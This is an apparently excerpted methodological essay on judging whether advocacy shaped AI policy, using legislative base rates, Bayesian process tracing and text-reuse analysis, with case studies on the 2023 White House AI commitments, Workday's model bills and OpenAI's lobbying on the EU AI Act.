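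*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined whether governments used what citizens told them in three AI consultations, one each in Australia (510 submissions), the United States (326) and Colombia (73). It concluded that officials did not appear responsive to the few people who took part.

The study covered only countries that publish the comments they receive, and it judged responsiveness largely from what governments then said and published. Officials can use an idea from a submission without mentioning it, or mention a submission and ignore it. The study is therefore good evidence that governments gave citizens little account of how they had used the comments, but weaker evidence that the comments had no effect.

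### Why blocking is easier than passing

A bill must pass every stage to become law, so its opponents need to defeat it at only one. Suppose a bill must get through a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers and then be signed, and has a 0.7 chance of passing each stage it reaches. Its overall chance is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 0.17. Supporters who make one stage certain raise this to 0.24, and those who make three certain raise it to 0.49, whereas opponents who are certain to win at one stage reduce it to zero.

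Defenders of existing policy also tend to agree with each other, because they all want to keep it. Advocates of change can be divided, and on 22 of the 98 issues in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, rival groups pushed for different changes. On 17 issues, nobody had organised to defend existing policy, in at least some cases because lack of attention left the proposal too far from success for anyone to bother opposing it.

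People who block policies often deserve less credit than their record suggests, because many of those policies would have failed anyway. A typical energy policy in Kang's data had an 8.4% chance of becoming law, so an opponent could have lowered that chance by at most 8.4 percentage points. A group that announced its opposition to ten such policies and did nothing else could expect to claim about nine victories.

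### Getting what you wanted and causing it

"Preference attainment" is the extent to which an advocate gets what it asked for. It is popular among researchers because they can measure it by comparing what a group wanted with what the government did. Most of the success figures in Baumgartner and colleagues' study measure preference attainment.

Preference attainment measures whether advocates got the policy they wanted, not whether they caused it. In their study, everyone on the same side of an issue wins or loses together, whether they ran the campaign or only signed a letter. The average issue had 23 advocates. If ten organisations support a bill and it passes, all ten have full preference attainment, including any whose work made no difference. The American consultation that Aaronson and Moreno examined was about openly released AI models, which its anonymous commenters strongly favoured.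 If the government had then decided not to restrict such models, those commenters would have got what they wanted, but so would any company that had lobbied for the same thing.

The measure can also miss influence. A group that expects a ban and gets it reduced to a reporting duty has not got what it wanted, but it may have changed the law more than anyone else. Similar positions can still be a useful place to start looking. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) matched lobby groups' papers with members' speeches, and they state that a match does not show that the lobby influenced the member.

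### How the choice of issues shifts the figures

The success rate in Kang's data depends heavily on which proposals a researcher counts. Of the 538 policies, 151 reached the floor of the House or Senate, and 45 of those became law. That is 8.4% of the policies introduced, but 30% of those that reached the floor. Journalists usually start even later, with proposals that have already become news.

Success rates can also understate influence, because interest groups may keep some proposals off the agenda, leaving no bill to count. In a summary of her work for the London School of Economics, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment but very valuable returns* (2015), Kang warns that her small estimates do not mean policy would stay the same if lobbying were banned, because lobbyists may shape which policies Congress discusses. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that the problems of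 the poor are missing from the congressional agenda, according to a review of their book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Early AI safety work may have had its largest effect on the agenda, by making catastrophic risk a subject for legislation at all, and these success rates would miss that effect.

### Starting ranges

Before looking at a case, it helps to know how often the outcome happens and the effort's probability of necessity, again assuming that the effort could only help.

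Kang estimates that lobbying without opposition adds 1.2 percentage points to a policy's chance of becoming law. If a policy would otherwise have an 8.4% chance and a coalition adds those 1.2 points, the chance that the policy needed the coalition, given that it passed, is 1.2 / 9.6, or about one in eight. With Kang's average effect of 0.05 points, that chance is below 1%. Baumgartner and colleagues' figures for a whole side with a large advantage in resources give 0.15 / 0.32, or 47%, if the statistical link between resources and success is causal.

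For blocking, their figures for defenders give 0.18 / 0.94, or 19%. The result for the Waxman–Markey bill is similar. Lobbying raised its chance of failure from 45% to 58%, so the chance that its failure depended on lobbying is 13 / 58, or 22%. This reflects the net effect of lobbying by both sides, so the opponents' own share was presumably larger.

The success rate of attempts to amend a policy is the hardest to estimate. Modest change, the usual result of compromise, occurred on at most about 13% of Baumgartner and colleagues' issues, and about a third of the comment citations in Love's study came with a change to the rule. Neither figure measures how often a group that asks for a particular clause gets it.

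| Claim | How often the outcome occurs | If it occurred, chance that the effort was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a measure | 5–30% within two years | 1–15% for one group, up to about 45% for a whole coalition |
| Blocking a measure | 70–90% within two years | Under 10% for most proposals, about 20% for a coalition in a close contest |
| Amending a text | 10–35%, very uncertain | Not measured, perhaps 5–50% |

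These ranges are rough judgements based on a few studies, and good evidence about a particular case should quickly outweigh them. They are most useful as a check against assuming that the best-known campaign must have been decisive, or that a campaign cannot have mattered because most fail. When a law has passed, something unusual has happened, and the evaluator still has to find out what caused it.

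In Baumgartner and colleagues' model, existing policy had a 0.12 chance of changing within two years without the administration's support for change and a 0.71 chance with it. If that difference were wholly causal, then by the same arithmetic the administration's support would have been necessary in 83% of the cases where policy changed with that support. The true figure is probably lower, since presidents tend to support changes that are already likely to succeed. Still, anyone who credits a campaign with a law should find out early whether the president or governor already wanted it, and if so, why.

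### How far the ranges carry over to AI

The state laws on frontier AI are the closest match to the cases in these studies, but only a loose one. The studies cover Congress, mostly between 1999 and 2008, on issues that industries had been lobbying over for decades. AI legislation was new, and opponents took time to organise. Passing a law may therefore have been easier in 2023 than the table implies, and harder once the well-funded opposition that Leicht described had formed. SB 53 probably had a better chance than an ordinary bill from the start, because it followed a report from a working group that the governor had set up.

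A better base rate for these laws would come from counting every frontier AI bill that state legislators introduced, including the ones that died in committee, and tracking provisions from bill to bill as Kang did.

The 5–30% range for passing a measure does not apply to whether a summit declaration or a set of White House commitments appears, because a government that invites other governments or companies to a public event badly wants a text at the end of it. Most of the uncertainty is about what the text contains, and the range for amendments is the nearest guide to that. Every government at a summit has to accept every sentence, so there too it is easier to block something than to add it.

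None of these studies gives a base rate for decisions that a company makes alone, such as dropping a contract or pausing training. Executives can act within days and do not need a majority in two legislative chambers. The right comparison would be how often companies change course because of staff petitions, bad publicity or their own safety policies.

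## Testing rival explanations against the record

The next step after making a starting estimate is to gather evidence about the case itself. Political scientists usually do this by process tracing. They list several explanations of an event, work out what traces each would have left between the cause and the decision, and then look for those traces.

### How to trace a decision

Suppose a governor signs an AI bill that she had threatened to veto. The first step is to write down explanations that are specific enough to be wrong. "Outside pressure worked" is too vague, but "phone calls from voters in the last two weeks made her afraid of a veto" is something the record could contradict. The second step is to list what each explanation predicts at every link in the chain:

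| Link | An adviser persuaded her | A phone campaign alarmed her | A large AI company stopped objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she changed her mind | The adviser's memo reached her office | Call numbers rose and staff counted them | The company told her staff it could accept the bill |
| While she was deciding | Staff discussed the memo's arguments | Staff discussed voters and polls | Staff asked what other companies thought |
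| In the outcome | Her signing statement follows the memo | She signs in public, with campaigners present | Late amendments match the company's requests |

The third step is to build a dated timeline. The most important date is when the governor changed her mind, which may be weeks before she signed, because nothing that happened after that date can have persuaded her. The fourth step is to look for the evidence, putting as much effort into the explanations one dislikes as into the favourite.

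The fifth step, which people often skip, is to record searches that found nothing. A useful entry gives the place searched, the dates covered and how likely the evidence was to turn up if the explanation were true. Without that estimate, a later reader cannot tell whether finding nothing counts against the explanation.

### Four kinds of test

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by how likely we would be to find it if an explanation were true and how likely if it were false. This gives four kinds of test, which Andrew Bennett and David Collier later developed. CeSIA's claim that it wrote the missing section of the UNESCO report on red lines can illustrate all four.

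A straw in the wind is evidence that is slightly more likely to exist if the explanation is true. An example would be CeSIA publishing its views on the behaviour of AI systems before the working group met. That would fit the claim, but many other groups had such views.

A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. For example, the claim that CeSIA caused the section to be added fails if the first draft CeSIA saw already contained that section. Passing this test proves little, since someone else could have caused the addition.

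A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false, such as an email in which the group's editor thanks CeSIA for the text and confirms that it was included. Not finding such an email would barely weaken the explanation, because the editor might have phoned instead.

A doubly decisive test confirms an explanation that passes it and rules out one that fails. A complete log of edits naming each writer would be such a test, since it would show whether CeSIA or someone else made the change. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate programmes, warns that this kind of evidence is rarely available.

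Bennett, writing in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), put the tests in terms of necessity and sufficiency: an explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, while passing a smoking-gun test is enough to support it. Real evidence is usually a matter of degree. The next table gives each test made-up probabilities and shows what happens to an explanation that started with a weight of 0.3:

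| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Weight if found | Weight if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

All four CeSIA examples concern whether CeSIA's text went into the report. To find out whether someone else would have noticed the gap, a researcher would need different evidence, such as other members' comments on the same draft.

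### Putting numbers on the evidence

The weights in the table come from Bayes' rule. Each explanation's new weight is its starting weight times the probability of the evidence under that explanation, divided by the total for all the explanations so that the new weights add up to 1. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, give step-by-step guidelines for doing this with qualitative evidence. In an appendix, they reanalyze Fairfield's earlier research on taxing economic elites in unequal democracies, using explicit Bayesian analysis instead of process-tracing tests. The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs have used the same logic to combine case studies with statistical data.

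Suppose a state's AI law contains a duty to report incidents, and a researcher wants to know where the duty came from. The starting weights are 0.3 for inside work, 0.3 for outside pressure and 0.4 for other causes. A records request then turns up an adviser's memo in the file of the official who drafted the law. All the numbers here are illustrative:

| Explanation | Starting weight | Chance of finding the memo | Product | New weight |
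|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside work | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Outside pressure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Other causes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.28, so the new weight on inside work is 0.18 / 0.28, or about 0.64. The memo is three times as likely under inside work as under outside pressure, and six times as likely as under other causes. These likelihood ratios determine how far the weights move. A memo with chances of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01 would have moved them by the same amount, because its ratios are the same.

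The calculation assumes that only one of the explanations is true, which is often false in politics. *2019 Addendum* (Collier, 2019) credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations may be compatible or may even include one another. Evaluators can account for this by treating each combination as a separate explanation. They can then test "press coverage got the adviser a meeting, and the adviser supplied the duty" against "the adviser would have got the meeting anyway".

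### Counting the same evidence twice

A month later, a newspaper reports that the adviser's memo shaped the law. If the reporter had read the same file, the article is about equally likely under every explanation once the memo is taken into account, so the weights should not change. Treating the article as new evidence with the same three probabilities would wrongly raise the weight on inside work from 0.64 to 0.87.

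The second document should be judged by how probable it is under each explanation, given that the first document exists. An interview in which the official remembers the memo might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 under the three explanations, since an official with the memo on file would probably remember it whichever one is true. The interview raises the weight on inside work only to 0.67.

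Sources on AI policy often repeat one another. For example, an organisation's annual report describes its part in a law, its funder quotes the report, and a podcast host quotes the funder. The funder and the host add no independent evidence, so the three count as one source.

### When missing evidence counts

Missing evidence counts against an explanation to the extent that the researcher should have found it if the explanation were true. In the example, the researcher had a 0.6 chance of finding the memo if inside work produced the duty, and so a 0.4 chance of finding nothing. The chance of finding nothing was 0.8 under outside pressure and 0.9 under other causes, so failing to find the memo lowers the weight on inside work from 0.3 to 0.17.

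Now suppose only one such memo in ten survives where researchers can find it. The chances of finding it fall to 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01, and an empty search lowers the weight on inside work only from 0.3 to 0.29. Finding the memo would still raise it to 0.64. Private work is therefore hard to rule out, but that is no reason to assume it happened, because finding no trace leaves its weight almost unchanged.

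Whether missing evidence counts against an explanation depends on who would have recorded it, whether they would have kept the record and whether they had a reason to publish it. An official's emails may be open to records requests, but an AI company's usually are not, and a phone call may leave no record with either one.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The seven companies made eight commitments, which included testing their systems before release, protecting model weights (the files that hold a trained model) and developing ways of marking AI-generated content. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, Politico's profile of the deputy White House chief of staff Bruce Reed, describes how this came about. Most of this timeline comes from it:

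- Early 2021: Reed hands a new colleague, Tim Wu, a written list of technology problems to work on. The last item is AI.
- October 2022: the White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- End of 2022: a national privacy bill fails in Congress, and ChatGPT comes out.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, and an open letter calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.
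- Spring 2023: Reed meets Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry.
- May 2023: at its meeting with the heads of four AI companies, the White House tells them to come back in a month with ideas for rules. On 30 May AI scientists and executives publish a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- June and July 2023: Reed's office puts together a text with the companies, and the White House announces it on 21 July.

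The explanation that the administration acted on its own aims passes every hoop test in this record. Reed had listed AI as a problem almost two years before ChatGPT. Before he joined the Biden White House, while advising Common Sense Media, he came to believe that advocates and government could compel technology companies to write new rules for their industry, which is close to what happened in 2023. The failure of the privacy bill had also strengthened the view that Congress was too slow. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reported that on the day of the announcement Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, said the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments but still needed legislation. The instruction to the companies in May is nearly smoking-gun evidence that the White House took the initiative.

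Commercial interest explains why the companies agreed. It predicts that they would mostly promise what they were already doing, and on some points they did. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies already did red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses). Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* added that several already published some information about their models. The July text also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it did not cover GPT-4.

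The companies may also have hoped to shape later laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had met at least 100 lawmakers by early July and had suggested safety requirements, possibly including government licensing or registration. His public proposals went further than the pledge, but licensing could suit an already large company, so they do not count strongly against a commercial motive.

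The evidence for outside pressure is weaker. The pause letter came before the May meeting, so it passes a hoop test on timing. The statement of 30 May came too late to have caused that meeting, though it could have affected the drafting. The White House account of the run-up mentioned meetings and earlier policies but no open letter. This omission is only slight evidence against the letters' influence, since governments rarely credit petitions in press releases. Pressure may also have worked through the companies. *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that rising calls for regulation gave companies a good reason to accept voluntary limits while trying to shape binding ones.

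The most direct testimony about inside work is Reed's statement that the meeting with Harris had hardened his belief that AI would shake American life. Harris's group had trusted access because Reed had helped set it up in 2018. But his statement implies that he already held the belief before the meeting, and he was already in charge of the administration's AI strategy. He told Politico that the danger to prepare for was losing the ability to tell what is real. That concern would more naturally lead to the commitment on marking AI-generated content than to the one on testing for biological weapons.

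The text of the White House commitments is better evidence that AI safety work had an influence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the passages on what companies should test for, including whether a model lowers the barriers to making biological weapons and whether it can copy itself. An official worried about scams, or a company worried about its customers, would be unlikely to think of testing for self-copying.

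The record does not show who put it there. It could have been an official such as Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, according to *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026). It could equally have been the companies, since OpenAI had let an outside research group test GPT-4 for this ability before releasing it. The ideas the companies sent back after the May meeting would probably settle the question.

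On this evidence, the White House would very probably have secured some pledge from AI companies in 2023 without any AI safety efforts. The chance was perhaps 80% or more, as a rough estimate, because an official who already wanted rules had lost faith in Congress, and the companies were willing. The case that safety work shaped the pledge's content is much stronger. Without that work, the chance that the text would have mentioned models copying themselves was perhaps one in five.

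### Whether the companies kept their promises

A company may do what it promised because it promised, or because it was going to do it anyway.

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 on 30 yes-or-no questions, using only what the companies had published by the end of that year. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

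Several results fit the view that companies mainly kept the promises that suited them. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces. Fourteen received full scores for marking AI-generated content, but many of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better.

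A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so some zeros are stronger evidence of neglect than others. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which is weak evidence because companies have security reasons not to describe their defences. Eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is much stronger evidence because these rewards work only if outsiders know about them.

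Compliance with the clause on self-copying was poor. A year after the announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they tested for every danger on the list. So whoever got the clause into the text had much less influence on what most companies did.

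A high score does not show that the pledge changed anything either. MIT Technology Review found more red-teaming and watermarking after a year, but the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) reported that it was unclear what the commitments had changed. Finding out would require a dated record of what each company did before July 2023, which the scores do not provide. The White House Accord of September 2026 will need the same kind of record, because AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to.

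### Objections to the method

The most common complaint about Bayesian analysis is that its probabilities are subjective. Nobody can measure the chance that an adviser's memo would be in a file, and a figure such as 0.6 can make a guess look like a finding. Bennett's review *A Seminal Achievement* (2022) reports Humphreys's reply that researchers have to make these judgements anyway, and that Bayesian analysis makes them transparent. Someone who writes that a memo "strongly suggests" influence has also judged how likely the memo would be without that influence, but has not stated that judgement.

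Writing the numbers down also shows where people disagree. Suppose a sceptic accepts every probability for the memo in the reporting-duty example but starts with weights of 0.1 for inside work, 0.3 for outside pressure and 0.6 for other causes. After the memo, each explanation has a weight of one third. The sceptic and the first researcher agree about the evidence, so they should argue about their starting weights. The exact numbers hardly matter if a conclusion holds across a wide range of plausible values. If it doesn't, the researcher should say so.

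An incomplete list of explanations is a more serious problem, because the weights always add up to 1 even if the true explanation is missing. In the same example, the official might have already decided on the reporting duty and asked the adviser for a memo to justify it. If this explanation starts at 0.2, with the other three reduced in proportion, and gives the memo a probability of 0.6, it ends at 0.35. Inside work then ends at 0.42 instead of 0.64. Reed's position in 2023 was close to this official's.

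No formula can supply an explanation that nobody has thought of. The weights are only comparisons among the explanations listed, so a researcher who thinks of another has to judge all the evidence again. Asking an opponent of the law, or someone who worked for a company that fought it, is an easy way to find more explanations. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) answers other doubts about how to apply the method and whether it is worth the effort, including confusion over what makes explanations mutually exclusive.

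Hindsight affects the probabilities researchers assign. Once they have seen the memo, they tend to feel that it was bound to be there if their favourite explanation is true. The order in which evidence arrives doesn't change the calculation, but it can greatly change the estimates used in it. The best protection is to write down the predictions before opening the files. When it is too late for that, a colleague who has not seen the evidence can estimate how likely it would be under each explanation.

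## Comparing the wording of advocates' documents and final texts

The record of the White House commitments does not show who wrote the passage about models copying themselves. A researcher could look for the same words in documents from before July 2023. A memo from that spring with nearly the same sentence would be a much better lead than a list of who attended which meeting, because people rarely write the same long sentence independently. This is called text reuse: the same or nearly the same wording appears in an advocate's document and in a later law, policy or declaration. It can be nearly conclusive evidence, but only of where the words came from.

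### How programs find shared wording

Suppose an advocacy group proposes this clause: "A developer shall report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering the incident." A later law contains this one: "A developer shall report any critical safety incident to the Department within 72 hours of discovering the incident." A program comparing the two documents first splits them into sentences and usually drops the very short ones because they match too easily.

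The simplest comparison searches one document for exact matches to every run of a set number of consecutive words, such as ten, in the other. The longest run that the two clauses share is five words ("critical safety incident to the"), so the search finds this match only if it uses runs of five words or fewer. Counts of matching runs can exaggerate the amount of copying because runs overlap. A single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 ten-word runs.

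Fuzzy matching tolerates small edits. It counts the character deletions and insertions needed to turn one sentence into the other, then divides by their combined length. The two clauses need 27 changes across 225 characters, so they are 12% different, or 88% alike. A common variant, the partial ratio, compares the shorter text with the most similar stretch of the longer one.

Text alignment algorithms find similar passages in two documents. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used one that Smith and Waterman devised in 1981 to match genetic sequences. It adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and returns the pair of passages with the highest score.

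None of these methods can detect a thorough paraphrase. "Companies must tell the Department about serious safety failures within three days" imposes much the same duty as the law's clause but shares hardly any of its wording. Sentence embeddings can detect such a paraphrase. A language model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and a program scores how similar two lists are, with 1 as a perfect match. Embeddings also produce more coincidental matches, because two groups can easily have the same idea independently.

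These scores don't measure how much a difference matters. The two reporting clauses are 88% alike, yet the one in the law gives companies only a fifth as much time as the other. Adding "not" to a long sentence would barely lower its score, so someone still has to read the matches.

### Thresholds and false matches

How similar two texts must be to count as a match depends on the purpose, because a low threshold lets in coincidences and a high one misses edited copies. According to Linder and colleagues, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, who traced proposals through the US Congress in 2015, compared only bills that shared at least five ten-word sequences, because they wanted passages that had been copied exactly. Linder's team thought this too strict for comparing 50 state legislatures, where a change of state name or formatting can break a sequence, so they scored the 500 most similar bills for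 each bill instead. They checked the scores against known facts, such as which bills the National Conference of State Legislatures had classed as covering the same policy.

Another useful check is to compare the advocate's document with older laws and bills. Their drafters could not have copied from it, so any matches show how often the method finds similar wording that did not come from the document. Matches may also mean that the advocate copied from the older text.

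Standard legal phrases cause many false matches. Linder and colleagues illustrate their algorithm by comparing an Alaska bill with one from North Carolina. Both contain the phrases "is amended by adding" and "compact for a balanced budget". Only the second phrase concerns policy, but a program that does not ignore standard legal phrases will count both as matches.

Shared definitions mislead in a similar way. Legislators often take their definition of artificial intelligence from an existing statute, so two bills can define it identically and have nothing else in common.

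The most troublesome false matches occur when a law and an advocate's paper both draw on an earlier document. The wording may also have reached the law through another state. New York reused much of California's wording in its frontier AI law, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law of July 2026 as the third in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set. A phrase in the Illinois law could therefore have started with an advocate who worked only in California.

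### Three model bills on AI

A model bill is a ready-made draft that an organisation offers to legislators. By 2015, political scientists were comparing state bills with these drafts. In *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies*, LaCombe, Audero and Spicka (2025) looked for the templates behind recent state bills on LGBTQ rights.

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, is the fullest study of this kind on AI. It compares 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills. Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, reportedly wrote one. The other two are the Online Civil Rights Act, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and a bill from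 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which supplies state legislators with model policies.

The team split every document into sentences, ignored those under ten words and scored the rest with the partial ratio. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences matched it at 80% or more. This is how many bills passed:

| Model bill | When it appeared | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
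|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | Released December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | Confidential, reported March 2024 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | Finalised August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The matches total 25, or about 1.4% of the 1,804 bills. That understates the reach of the model bills, because most of the bills dealt with other subjects, such as deepfakes, schools and task forces. Only 319 were in the group on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, where the Workday and Lawyers' Committee drafts belong. The 21 matches with those two drafts would be about 7% of that group.

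The clearest match is between the Lawyers' Committee draft and a federal bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. When Pham and colleagues plotted the sentences of the two documents against each other, the matches appeared in almost the same order in both, with a break where the bill's drafters had left out the section on data security. Shared legal phrases would not produce that pattern. The Lawyers' Committee also endorsed the bill, which is consistent with the textual evidence. The ACLU endorsed it too and therefore had a stake in the subject, although the study applied the same rule to all three model bills.

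A threshold of ten matching sentences is sensible for sorting 1,804 bills, but it is a crude test of influence. A long model bill can meet it more easily than a short one because it has more sentences that could match. The threshold also doesn't account for what the sentences do, as the Workday case shows.

### How the Workday count compares with The Record's

In March 2024 The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported that bills in six states (California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington) closely resembled central parts of Workday's draft. Pham and colleagues confirmed all but Connecticut's, which fell below their threshold, and added an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not listed.

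Some of the strongest evidence of contact comes from Connecticut. James Maroney, the senator behind the bill, told The Record that Workday executives had sent him their draft and that he had considered its ideas. The Record found that key language in his bill matched the draft almost word for word. The bill may have failed the later test because Maroney was still revising it, and Pham's team used only the most recent version of each bill. They also cut bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI keywords, keeping 23% of the text on average.

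The Record had concentrated on one clause, which limited each bill, with slight differences in wording, to automated tools that someone had developed, marketed or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. Critics said that an employer could escape the law by declaring that its software was not the controlling factor. An adviser who got only that clause into a bill would have changed it more than one who supplied ten sentences of definitions, but only the second adviser would count under the ten-sentence rule.

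Contact with Workday does not explain every match. The company denied lobbying on AI rules in Illinois or Rhode Island, although both states had matching bills. The wording could have come through other legislators. Maroney ran a working group of lawmakers from many states, and Clyde Shavers, the sponsor in Washington state, had talked to a California legislator as well as to Workday. In California, however, Workday said in the sponsor's press release that it had contributed to the bill. A Workday executive also presented to Maroney's group on 1 March 2024, but all six bills were already public, so the presentation cannot explain their wording.

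Dates can also leave it unclear who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 match Workday's draft, but Pham and colleagues do not know when Workday began sharing it, and they note that the bills may have influenced the draft. Similarly, the Lawyers' Committee bill came out in December 2023 but matches four bills introduced that year. Its writers may have borrowed from those bills or shown drafts to legislators early, or sponsors may have added the wording in later amendments. ALEC finalised its draft in August 2024, after most state legislatures had finished their sessions, so the direction of copying also needs checking for the two matching bills from that year.

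Matches with Workday's draft dropped to one in early 2025, though that figure covers only three and a half months. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed. If so, exposing a text can reduce its use, and a later count of matches would understate the company's peak influence.

### Rare copying between states, common copying in schools

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference paper covering more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, also found that copying between states was rare and consisted mostly of definitions. Repetition within a state was common. Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, covers a similar set of bills and is probably part of the same project. She found that much of the repetition came from sponsors who reintroduced a bill in a later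 session or filed duplicates in the same one. She concluded that similarity often reflects routine and political signalling more than the spread of a policy.

A count of an advocate's successes should include each proposal only once, even if a sponsor files it several times. Of the nine bills that resemble Workday's draft, three are from Illinois and two are from California, and some of those five may be repeats.

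*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,539 pages of documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Wyoming had used a template from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative, word for word, and West Virginia and Utah had adapted it. Across the documents, the researchers counted 6,239 shared ten-word sequences. Using embeddings, they also counted 88 shared sentences with a similarity of 0.98 or more, which they treated as verbatim. They repeated the comparisons with sequences of five and eight words, and with similarity thresholds of 0.90 for near-duplicates and 0.80 for close paraphrase. Reporting several thresholds lets readers see whether a finding depends on the one chosen.

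Copying is probably easier in school guidance because education departments were short of time and expertise, the guidance is not binding, and TeachAI wrote its template for others to use. A bill's sponsor, its opponents and the legislature's drafting office may all change its wording. The school figures are therefore not a reliable guide to how often advocates' wording ends up in law.

The researchers also found that the documents cite other states' work 61 times, but only eight of those citations acknowledge adopting something from it. Comparing the texts can therefore reveal reuse that a count of citations would miss. Similarity counts cannot show who copied whom, as the researchers state. One of the two lead authors disclosed that he had helped write Washington state's guidance.

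### OpenAI's white paper on the EU AI Act

In September 2022, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act to officials at the European Commission and the Council, which represents member governments. TIME obtained the paper through freedom of information requests, and Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, compared it with the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

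The draft law reserved its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk by default. It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have included systems whose output could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and wanted to be able to update a system for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

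| OpenAI's request | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems not high-risk by default | Earlier wording gone, with lighter separate duties for "foundation models" | Separate duties for general-purpose models, heavier for the most powerful |
| No high-risk label just because output could pass for human | Amendment absent | Duties to mark AI-generated content, without a high-risk label for that reason alone |
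| Exemptions for minor uses in employment and education | An exemption for systems that only assist human decisions | Exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." The outcome matched the requests on these points, but such a match, called preference attainment, is weaker evidence of influence than shared wording, because other people wanted the same things. Google and Microsoft had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk purpose, not on those that build general-purpose systems. Some legislators may have reached the same view on their own. OpenAI's paper also went to the Commission and the Council, while the text was Parliament's, so the case for its influence needs evidence that its argument reached members of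 Parliament.

Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.3 that OpenAI's paper was a reason the amendment disappeared. If the paper was a reason, the amendment's absence is certain. If it was not, the absence might still have had a probability of 0.7, given the other lobbying and how often amendments fail. The absence then raises the researcher's probability only to about 0.38. Now suppose the final text had contained a distinctive 30-word sentence from the paper. That might have a probability of 0.3 if the paper was the source and 0.003 if it was not. Starting again from 0.3, the researcher's probability that the paper was the source would rise to about 0.98. These numbers are invented, but any plausible figures would show a large gap between the two kinds of evidence.

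The final Act weakens the claim of a simple victory. It requires the builders of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, although these companies had wanted the burden to fall on others. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported a separate category for foundation models, but Perrigo's account does not indicate that the 2022 paper proposed one.

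### What shared words can establish

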